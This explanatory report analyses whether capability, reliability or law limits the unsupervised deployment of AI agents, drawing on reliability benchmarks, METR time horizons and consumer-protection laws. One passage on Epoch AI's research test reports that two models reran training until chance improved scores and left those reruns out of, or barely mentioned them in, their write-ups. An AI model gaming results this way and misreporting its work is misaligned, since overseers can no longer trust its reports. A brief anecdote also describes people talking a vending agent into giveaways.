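# Diagnosing Whether Capability, Reliability or Law Limits the Deployment of Autonomous AI Agents

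## What it means for capability, reliability or law to be the limit

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, moving money or steering a vehicle, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers and carry passengers, but in much of this work a person still approves what the agent does. There are three common explanations. The agent may be unable to do the work, it may do the work too unreliably to be left unsupervised, or the law may forbid unsupervised use or require a human. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so anyone who forecasts the spread of agents or regulates them needs a way to tell which one applies to a given job.

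Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. When a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, the agent has to look up the order, check the returns policy, work out the amount and send the money. Capability is the limit if the agent cannot judge from a photograph whether the kettle broke in the post or after delivery, however often it tries. Reliability is the limit if it usually gets the amount right but occasionally refunds the whole order instead of one item. Law is the limit if it does all of this well but the customer lives in a country where she can insist on a person. The three cases look the same from outside because in each one a clerk has to approve the refund.

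### The terms

An autonomous agent takes actions through tools or machinery without a person approving each one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses a looser definition, which covers systems that act independently towards complex goals under limited human oversight. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "full autonomy" for AI that both makes decisions and puts them into effect without human approval, and this section uses that stricter sense. The paper also distinguishes goals from solutions. For example, a shop sets the goal (settle refund requests within the policy) and the agent chooses the steps, so nobody can list its possible mistakes in advance.

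Deployment is real use with real consequences. A description of it has to give the task, the place and the degree of human checking. Two shops have both deployed a refund agent if a clerk approves every refund in the first and a clerk reads fifty transcripts each Friday in the second. The agent runs unchecked only in the second shop, meaning that refunds go out before anyone looks at them.

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, even if only in some attempts. Reliability is whether it does such a task every time under ordinary variation, with any failures being foreseeable and limited. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four closely matching parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency means that repeated runs give the same result. Robustness means that the agent still works when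 a request is rephrased or a tool is faulty. Predictability means that its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm.

They also ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One simulates customer service with refunds, booking changes and cancellations, which is close to the refund agent's work. Models that could solve a task often failed it on at least one of five runs, and the most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund. The customers were simulated, and the team used only 26 customer-service tasks after leaving out those with known errors, so the error rates do not transfer to a real shop, though the type of error probably does.

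A legal constraint is a ban, a permit, a licensing rule or a required human sign-off that prevents unsupervised use.

### When loosening a limit changes something

An agent runs a task unchecked only if it can do the task, does it consistently enough, and has the law's permission. With each term equal to 1 or 0,

$$U \le C \times R \times L$$

where *U* is 1 if the agent runs the task unchecked, *C* is 1 if it is capable of the task, and *L* is 1 if the law allows unchecked use. *R* is 1 if the agent reaches the required reliability, meaning the success rate above which running it unchecked costs less than checking it. The sign is ≤ because something else entirely can still keep *U* at 0.

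*R* depends on the deployment as much as on the agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. If a shop used an agent with the same 90% success rate to handle 1,000 refund requests a day without review, it would get about 100 of them wrong.

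The terms are multiplied together, so a zero in any one of them stops the agent, and raising the others doesn't change that. The following numbers for the shop are invented to illustrate this.

| Requests per day | Can the agent do it? | Consistently enough? | Does the law allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | yes | yes | yes |
| 200 | yes | no | yes |
| 100 | yes | yes | no |
| 50 | yes | no | no |
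| 150 | no | no | yes |

A constraint is binding if loosening it, with all else unchanged, would increase deployment. The agent handles 500 requests unchecked. Repealing the legal rule would add 100, and making the agent sufficiently reliable would add 200, so law and reliability are both binding. Greater capability alone would add nothing. If a new model solved some of the last 150 requests, but only in some attempts, those requests would move from "cannot" to "not consistently enough" and the clerk would still handle them.

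This definition does not handle the 50 requests that fail on two counts well. Neither repeal nor better reliability alone releases them, so a researcher who loosens one limit at a time would conclude that neither matters for these requests. Making both changes adds 350 requests, 50 more than the sum of their separate effects. One-at-a-time tests will understate both limits wherever such cases are common.

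The shadow price of a constraint is the value gained by loosening it by one unit. It is zero if the constraint does not bind. Suppose the shop saves $4 on each request completed without a clerk. Exempting one more request from the legal rule is worth $4 if it comes from the 100 and nothing if it comes from the 50. So the shadow price of a rule depends on which part of it the legislature relaxes.

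This way of thinking comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked why broad economic reforms had raised growth in some countries and done little in others. They modelled an economy with many distortions and gave each a multiplier, λ, equal to the welfare gain from slightly reducing that distortion, leaving aside its effects on the others. This shadow price falls to zero when the constraint stops binding. They argued that a government with limited political capital should target the distortion with the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing does little to slow growth in a country where investors see nothing worth building. On their reading, Brazil and El Salvador reformed a great deal in the 1990s without necessarily addressing the binding constraint. The Dominican Republic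 got around its constraint with modest reforms and grew fast for more than a decade, until weak institutions became the bigger problem and a banking crisis followed. They also warned that easing one distortion can make another worse. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, objects that the method seldom yields priorities in practice, because almost any issue can be shown to be a major constraint in some context. This is less of a problem for a single agent and a single task than for a national economy, but it is a good reason to want tests that can come out negative, such as those the three economists based on the price people pay for whatever is scarce.

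### Two ways the law can act

The law can hold back the refund agent by forbidding its use or by increasing the liability for its mistakes. If the law would still block an agent that never made mistakes, the obstacle is usually the ban rather than the liability.

In Spain, the law would limit the use of even a flawless customer service agent, at least for some customers. Law 10/2025, in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), prohibits automated answering as the only means of customer service. A customer who contacts the company by phone or electronically can ask for a person at any point, and the company must meet 95% of such requests, on average, in under three minutes. The law covers basic services such as energy, transport and post, and also other companies with at least 250 employees, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The rule does not stop an agent from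 refunding a customer who is content with automated service, so how much it limits deployment depends on how many customers ask for a person.

California has a milder version, AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. It applies to companies with revenue of $500 million or more, according to *Customer Service Wait Times* (Lee, 2026). When a customer asks for a human, these companies must make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes, or else schedule an appointment (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the June version, stresses that the bill does not prohibit chatbots. That version set civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones, and only public prosecutors could seek them.

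An earlier California law, on food delivery, is harder to classify. According to Customer Experience Dive, delivery platforms may still use automation for complaints but must offer a human when the automation cannot resolve the problem. This requirement applies less often as the agent improves, and would never apply to an agent that resolved every complaint.

British law works mainly through liability. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, lists refunds as a use that businesses may already be exploring. A business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and possibly an order to compensate customers. The guidance calls for a human in the loop, but in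 its refund example this means only that someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers, which a shop can do after it has paid the refund.

Liability belongs in *R* because a higher cost per failure raises the required reliability. An agent that improves enough can meet that requirement with no change in the statute, whereas no improvement helps against a prohibition until legislators act. The distinction is less clear in practice because the cost of a failure is hard to estimate in advance. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for agents and machines is not absolute but depends on whether the user could foresee the risk and what precautions the user took, and that an autonomous system's errors are often hard to foresee. A cautious company may treat a liability it cannot estimate much as it would treat a ban.

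The same distinction limits how far lessons from self-driving vehicles apply to software. According to Reed and colleagues, vehicle regulation tends to require testing and certification before anyone may use the technology, so the law either allows its use or prohibits it. A company that deploys a refund agent usually faces liability instead, plus a duty to provide a human for customers who ask. A city's experience with allowing driverless cars is therefore good evidence about software only where a statute similarly bars the agent.

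### Why the answer changes with task, place and date

A small change in the task can change what limits deployment. The consumer column *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes a PayPal customer who lost $125 to hackers and got stuck with an automated assistant that repeatedly offered to connect her to a human but never did. If an algorithm had instead denied her knee surgery, the law in a growing number of US states would have required a licensed human's involvement. The law may therefore limit the use of agents for surgery decisions but not for small payment disputes, even if one company used the same model for both.

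Legal limits on an agent can vary by country, even within the EU. EU law requires traders to offer traditional contact channels such as a telephone number, but Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* points out that EU consumers have no right across all sectors to demand human contact when they meet a chatbot. A shop that sells across the EU can therefore run the same refund agent under Spain's three-minute rule in Spain and under no such rule in a member state without a comparable law.

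An agent's reliability also depends on where it is deployed, because customers differ. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The first attempt lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into steep discounts. Some months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, performance improved substantially in Anthropic's offices. The same system was then installed at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The agent and the law were the same in both offices. This is one anecdote about models from 2025, and journalists may have tried harder than most customers to make the system fail, but it suggests that a success rate measured at one site may not hold at another.

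Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some types and August 2028 for others. An agent used in a listed high-risk area, such as access to education, will be in a different legal position before and after the date that applies to it. Most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but they are not necessarily high-risk, and a refund agent probably isn't. Models change faster than statutes, so a finding about capability or reliability usually becomes outdated sooner than one about law.

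A claim like "regulation is holding back customer-service agents" is too broad to be true or false. Some of the disagreement over whether capability, reliability or law is the limit may arise because people have different jobs in mind.

### Limits outside the three

Sometimes an agent can do a task reliably and legally but is still not deployed. All three shadow prices are then zero. A diagnosis must allow for this result, because otherwise it will attribute the lack of deployment to capability, reliability or law even when none of them is the limit.

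Price can also limit deployment. A shop with twenty refunds a week may save less than the agent costs to set up and run. The running cost is also hard to budget for because computing use can vary a great deal between runs of the same task, as Rabanser and colleagues found.

Old systems are another obstacle. If the shop keeps its orders in a database that other software cannot reach, the agent cannot issue refunds through it. A more skilled agent could work the clerk's screen directly, so this could also be called a lack of capability. A workable rule is to call the limit integration if today's agent would do the job once the shop built the connection.

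Customers may also not want the service. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. The survey reflects the chatbots of that year and doesn't establish why people preferred to wait. If they disliked assistants for wasting their time, as the committee's analysis suggests, the lack of demand is a reliability problem and would shrink as agents improved, but it would persist if they simply prefer dealing with people.

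Organised opposition can also limit deployment. A union, the Communications Workers of America, District 9, sponsored AB 1609 with the support of a number of labour organisations, while the California Bankers Association and other industry groups opposed it. The labour opposition to deployment became a statute, so a diagnosis would record it under law. If a union won the same guarantee in a contract with one employer, the contract would restrict the agent just as firmly, and repealing AB 1609 would not lift that restriction.

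## Telling capability failures from reliability failures in test results

An average score does not show whether an agent is limited by capability or reliability. If a shop's refund agent gets 60% of its test cases right, it may be unable to do the other 40%, or it may be able to do all of them but get each one wrong some of the time. The shop can find out which by giving it the same cases again.

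### Running each task several times

A tester runs every task *k* times and marks each run as a pass or a fail. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of the *k* runs, and pass^k is the share that it solved in all of them. Together they sort the tasks:

- always solved: pass^k
- sometimes solved: pass@k minus pass^k
- never solved: 100% minus pass@k

Failures on a task point to a capability limit if the agent never solves it, and to a reliability limit if the agent solves it on some runs, because the agent has then shown that it can do the task.

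Suppose two refund agents each attempt 100 tasks five times, and both average a 60% success rate. The steady agent solves the same 60 tasks on every run and never solves the other 40. The erratic agent has an independent 60% chance of solving each task on each run. It fails a given task on all five runs with probability $0.4^5$, about 1%, and solves it on all five with probability $0.6^5$, about 8%.

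| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Tasks always solved | 60 | 8 |
| Tasks sometimes solved | 0 | 91 |
| Tasks never solved | 40 | 1 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Capability limits the steady agent. If the shop can recognise the kinds of request that the agent always gets right, it can leave those to the agent and have the clerk handle the rest. The erratic agent can do almost everything, but reliability limits it because the clerk has to keep checking every kind of request.

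The last row shows outcome consistency, a measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. For a task with success rate *p* it equals $(2p-1)^2$, and the tester averages it over all tasks. It is 1 when the agent always passes or always fails the task, and 0 when the agent passes half the time. The erratic agent scores $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$.

With five runs, the erratic agent would score higher than that on average. The tester has to use the observed success rate, which differs from the true rate by chance, and this adds $4p(1-p)/k$ to the expected score. The erratic agent would average about 0.23, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2. Because the added amount shrinks as the number of runs, $k$, grows, consistency scores from different numbers of runs are not comparable.

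Five runs are also too few to judge any single task. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the task would probably be counted as "never solved". An agent that passes all five runs could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that an agent fails a task less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. The split is an estimate for the whole set of tasks, and a tester who cares about a particular task needs to run it many more times.

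More runs won't distinguish a capability failure from a reliability failure if the agent can pass by guessing. If the only choice is to refund or refuse, an agent that can't tell whether a kettle broke in the post will still be right about half the time. This looks like a reliability problem, but the agent lacks the capability. The tester should compare the agent's success rate with the rate expected from guessing.

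Identical runs also leave out the ordinary variation an agent meets in use. An agent that always understands "I want my money back" but never understands "please reverse the charge" will appear perfectly reliable in a test that uses only the first wording.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton therefore varied the conditions as well as repeating the runs. They used the simulated customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. They ran each task five times and turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as server load.

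The team then changed one thing at a time. They reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools time out or return errors with 20% probability, and altered the names and formats the tools used. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a separate language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how badly. This gave twelve metrics across the four dimensions.

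| Dimension | Metrics | Results for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; same use of time and money | Outcomes still inconsistent; similar actions in varying order; large swings in resource use |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faulty tools, with changed formats and with reworded instructions, each relative to normal accuracy | Most models near the maximum for faults and formats; rewording still hurts many, with modest gains |
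| Predictability | Calibration (whether 80% confidence means 80% success); discrimination (whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures); the Brier score, which combines both | Calibration noticeably better; discrimination better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of harm when the agent breaks one | Violations much rarer; most of low or moderate severity |

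The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reported safety separately because an average would hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The team suggests that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results do not cover the GPT-6 and Fable generations.

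The lack of progress on consistency can mislead, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five gets full marks for consistency on it. Suppose an old model always solves 20 tasks out of 100, solves each of another 20 half the time and never solves the other 60. A new model always solves 80 and solves each of the other 20 half the time. Leaving chance aside, both have an outcome consistency of 0.8, but pass^5 rises from about 20% to about 80%, which would make the new model far more useful to a shop.

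The same arithmetic may help explain why smaller models in the study were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they fail the hard tasks every time.

The team deliberately excluded accuracy from these metrics to see whether reliability improves independently of it. The gap they found between pass@k and pass^k is better evidence of a reliability limit.

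### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The two hours are the expert's working time, not the agent's, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

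METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them METR paid skilled professionals to do the task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

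where *p* is the predicted success rate, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. The horizon for any other success rate follows from rearranging:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures posted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a *β* of about 0.8, and the same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could swing the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only an extrapolation, but it gives some idea of how much shorter a task has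 to be before the same agent could do it almost every time.

A horizon does not distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one, because the curve depends on average success and both average 60%. But METR also looked at GPT-5's results on individual tasks. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks about half the time, then roughly two thirds of its failed runs were on tasks it could not do at all. Near GPT-5's horizon, capability was the larger limit, but reliability was also a substantial one.

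Unreliability on easy tasks can also inflate the 50% horizon. A METR analysis from March 2026 replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The original failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, and a gentler slope predicts more success on very long tasks.

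By then METR was running out of long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is far beyond the old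 16-hour mark, so the estimate depends heavily on the new tasks. Cotra noted that the human times for long tasks in the earlier set were more often guesses than measurements. This problem probably gets worse as tasks get longer.

### Whether reliability keeps pace with capability

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. For cybersecurity tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that horizons doubled every eight months at both success rates, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026 it put the doubling time for the 80% horizon at 4.7 months, and later models have exceeded that trend.

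In METR's formula, the horizons for all success rates grow by the same factor if *β* stays the same from model to model. The March analysis gives some support for a constant *β*, because curves that shared one slope across all models predicted results on held-out tasks better than curves with a separate slope for each model.

This is compatible with the Princeton finding that reliability has hardly improved, because the two groups measured different things. An 80% horizon grows when a model becomes able to do more tasks, even if it is no more consistent on the tasks it could already do. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to exclude that kind of gain. So newer models may complete longer tasks at every success rate that METR measures and still be about as inconsistent on a given task as their predecessors.

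The two views do make different predictions at very high success rates. METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and in one of its alternative fits it capped the success rate at 99.5% to allow for this. Under such a cap, a model would have no 99.9% horizon, however long its 50% horizon became. We can infer almost nothing from the 50% and 80% horizons about whether the cap exists or whether it rises with each generation of models.

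Testers could settle this by taking short tasks that current models can plainly do, running each one hundreds of times with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and repeating the experiment on each new generation of models. If METR is right and *β* stays near 0.8, the odds of failing any given task should fall by about 43% every time the 50% horizon doubles. If the failure rate levels off while the horizon keeps growing, the Princeton team's concern is justified and reliability needs separate work. METR could start with its existing runs by publishing for every model the always, sometimes and never split it gave for GPT-5.

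Until someone does this, METR's expectation is well supported for success rates up to about 80% but is mostly a guess at 99%. Forecasts of when agents will run unsupervised often depend on the 99% figure.

### Tasks that agents still could not do

Capability may still be the limit on inventing new methods in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to devise a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), lets a model learn from written feedback on its failures, such as error messages, whereas current methods use only a score for each attempt.

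Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the human paper. Each had to think of an idea, implement it, run experiments and beat a strong existing method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But its method slowed training, and the evaluators credited it with 15% when they compared results at similar training times. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

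Neither model came near the target, which suggests a capability failure. But this is only one target, and applying the rule for never-solved tasks strictly would require several inventions and many attempts at each.

While Epoch AI was finishing its write-up, newer models came out that had probably seen the human paper in training, which gave the test a partly accidental control. These models no longer had to invent anything, yet they still did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the human technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Carrying out the idea was therefore an obstacle as well as coming up with it. Some of that difficulty could be a reliability failure, since Fable 5.1 might have persisted on another run.

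A separate problem was that Sol and Fable 5 repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Even if such a model sometimes made a real discovery, a person would have to check every result to find it, so more capability alone would not allow it to work unsupervised.

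Other tests gave similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several models, including Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a research task without internet access, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A success rate of zero is stronger evidence of a capability limit than a low rate, though here the rate depends on what METR's staff counted as useful. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast, so these results may soon be outdated.

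### How tests mislead

Faulty answer keys make capability look worse than it is. If the key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer fails on every run, and the task is counted as never solved. An audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set. Calibration was also better, because agents no longer looked overconfident when they were sure of a correct answer. Consistency did not reliably change, as expected if a wrong key turns a steady success into a steady failure.

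This problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose 5 tasks out of 100 have bad keys. If an agent never solves 40 tasks, those 5 are an eighth of its failures, but if it never solves 6, they are most of them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, considers the software benchmark SWE-Bench effectively saturated now that Claude Mythos Preview scores 93.9% on it, and notes that about 6% of the labels in a well-known set of test images are wrong or ambiguous. Evaluators should read every never-solved task before attributing the failure to the agent.

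A low score can also be the fault of the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and decides what stays in its memory. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a case from the reasoning benchmark ARC, where the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from memory. When testers kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. Someone who saw only the first score would have blamed the model for a weakness that was largely in the scaffold.

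Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different reliability profiles. METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small separate set of tasks. Changing the test software does not always matter much. When METR (2026) switched to a different evaluation system and a new set of tasks, its estimates for 14 models mostly stayed within the old margins of error. For a shop that buys a finished refund agent, it makes sense to test the model and scaffold together. If they fail, it is worth trying another scaffold before waiting for a better model.

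Published tasks can instead make an agent look more capable than it is, if it has seen the answers in training. In METR's analysis, removing the handful of public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at the kind of optimisation problem that many of them involve.

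Most benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's tasks, for example, are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

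*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because they rely on extrapolation, but METR and Epoch AI found a gap in the same direction. A good score on tidy tasks is therefore weak evidence that capability no longer limits an agent on a messy job.

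Finally, time horizons depend on accurate measurements of how long tasks take humans. METR's professionals came to each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, so an experienced employee would probably need less time. The times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that correcting for the noise could cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%. METR's human times also leave out people who tried a task and failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

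How long a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This doesn't affect pass@k or pass^k, which don't use human times. A shop can run an agent several times on each of its own refund requests and separate capability failures from reliability failures without knowing how long a clerk would take.

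## Working out how reliable an agent must be to run unchecked

Once a shop knows that its refund agent can do the job but sometimes makes mistakes, it has to decide how many it can accept. That limit depends on how much a mistake costs and how much it costs to catch one, so no single success rate makes an agent ready for unsupervised work.

### The break-even success rate

Let *p* be the agent's success rate, *c* the cost of checking one task and *L* the extra cost of a failure that nobody catches. (*L* here stands for loss, not law.) Suppose for now that checking catches every error. Checking then costs *c* on every task, while running unchecked costs *L* on the share of tasks that go wrong, 1 − *p*. Running unchecked is cheaper when

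$$(1-p)L < c \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

The required reliability is therefore 1 − *c*/*L*. For a code change that costs $20 to review and $100 to undo, it is 80%. For a payment that costs $5 to review and loses $5,000 if it is wrong, it is 99.9%. An agent that gets 95% of both jobs right is reliable enough to make the code changes unchecked, but its error rate is 50 times too high for the payments.

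| Job | Cost of checking | Cost of a failure | Required reliability | Average loss per unchecked task at 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | $20 | $100 | 80% | $5 |
| Payment | $5 | $5,000 | 99.9% | $250 |

Real reviewers miss things. If checking catches only a share *d* of the errors, it prevents an average loss of (1 − *p*)*dL* per task, and the required reliability falls to

$$1 - \frac{c}{dL}$$

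If the reviewer catches only half of the bad code changes, the reliability the agent needs to run unchecked falls from 80% to 60%. The agent is no safer, but the review prevents fewer losses. If the reviewer catches fewer than one bad change in five, the review costs more than it saves, however bad the agent is. The formula only compares using the agent with and without review, so if both lose money, the shop should leave the job to a person.

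Reviewers probably also catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, because it is hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens. The monotony of supervising a partly automated car, for example, can wear down a driver's attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

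### What moves the threshold

Automatic tests can strengthen or weaken the case for running an agent unchecked. Suppose a coding agent succeeds 70% of the time and tests block half of its bad changes. The bad changes that get through cost an average of $15 per task, which is less than the $20 cost of a review, so the agent can run unchecked with the tests but not without them. But if the tests instead help a reviewer work faster and cut the cost of a review to $5, the reliability required to run unchecked rises from 80% to 95%, because cheaper reviews are worth doing even for an agent that fails less often.

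Reversibility lowers *L*. If a bank holds each payment for a day and someone usually spots a mistake in time, the average cost of a wrong payment might fall from $5,000 to $500, which would lower the required reliability to 99%. Software can also make some errors reversible within a task. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier state after an error. The system improved success on long tasks across several models.

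Liability raises *L*. If a wrong refund costs the shop $100 and a check costs $5, the agent needs a 95% success rate to run unchecked. If one wrong refund in a hundred also brings a $10,000 penalty, the average cost of a wrong refund doubles to $200 and the agent needs 97.5%. Liability also determines whose losses the shop counts. A shop that refunds a customer too little may lose nothing, so without liability it might run the agent at a success rate its customers would not accept.

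The shop can also apply the threshold separately to any group of tasks it can recognise in advance. An agent that handles 90% of all payments correctly might handle 99.95% of the routine half correctly.

### Long tasks

If a task has *N* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *s*, the whole task succeeds with probability $s^N$. At 99% per step, the chance of completing the task falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) and to about 37% at 100 steps. For a 100-step payment task to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.999% of the time, which allows about one error in 100,000 steps.

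But $s^N$ is the chance of a flawless run, and an agent that notices and repairs its errors can succeed without one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a simple model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an unrepaired error has a 5% chance of ruining the task. If the agent can't make repairs, it has about a 5% chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired error. If it has a 50% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, the chance rises to about 73%.

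Measured repair rates are much lower, at least for small models. *ReflectPO* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on two sets of multi-turn tasks and had a stronger model mark the wrong steps. 79% of runs contained an error on one set and 96% on the other. Qwen later repaired 19% of its wrong steps and fully repaired 14% of the runs that contained errors.

Larger models may well do better, but a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at correcting its own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of older models in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 27% of its own errors without outside help, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected only 17%. The errors that a stronger model still makes may be the ones it is least able to detect. The survey also reports that self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback, which is a good reason to give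 agents tests they can run themselves.

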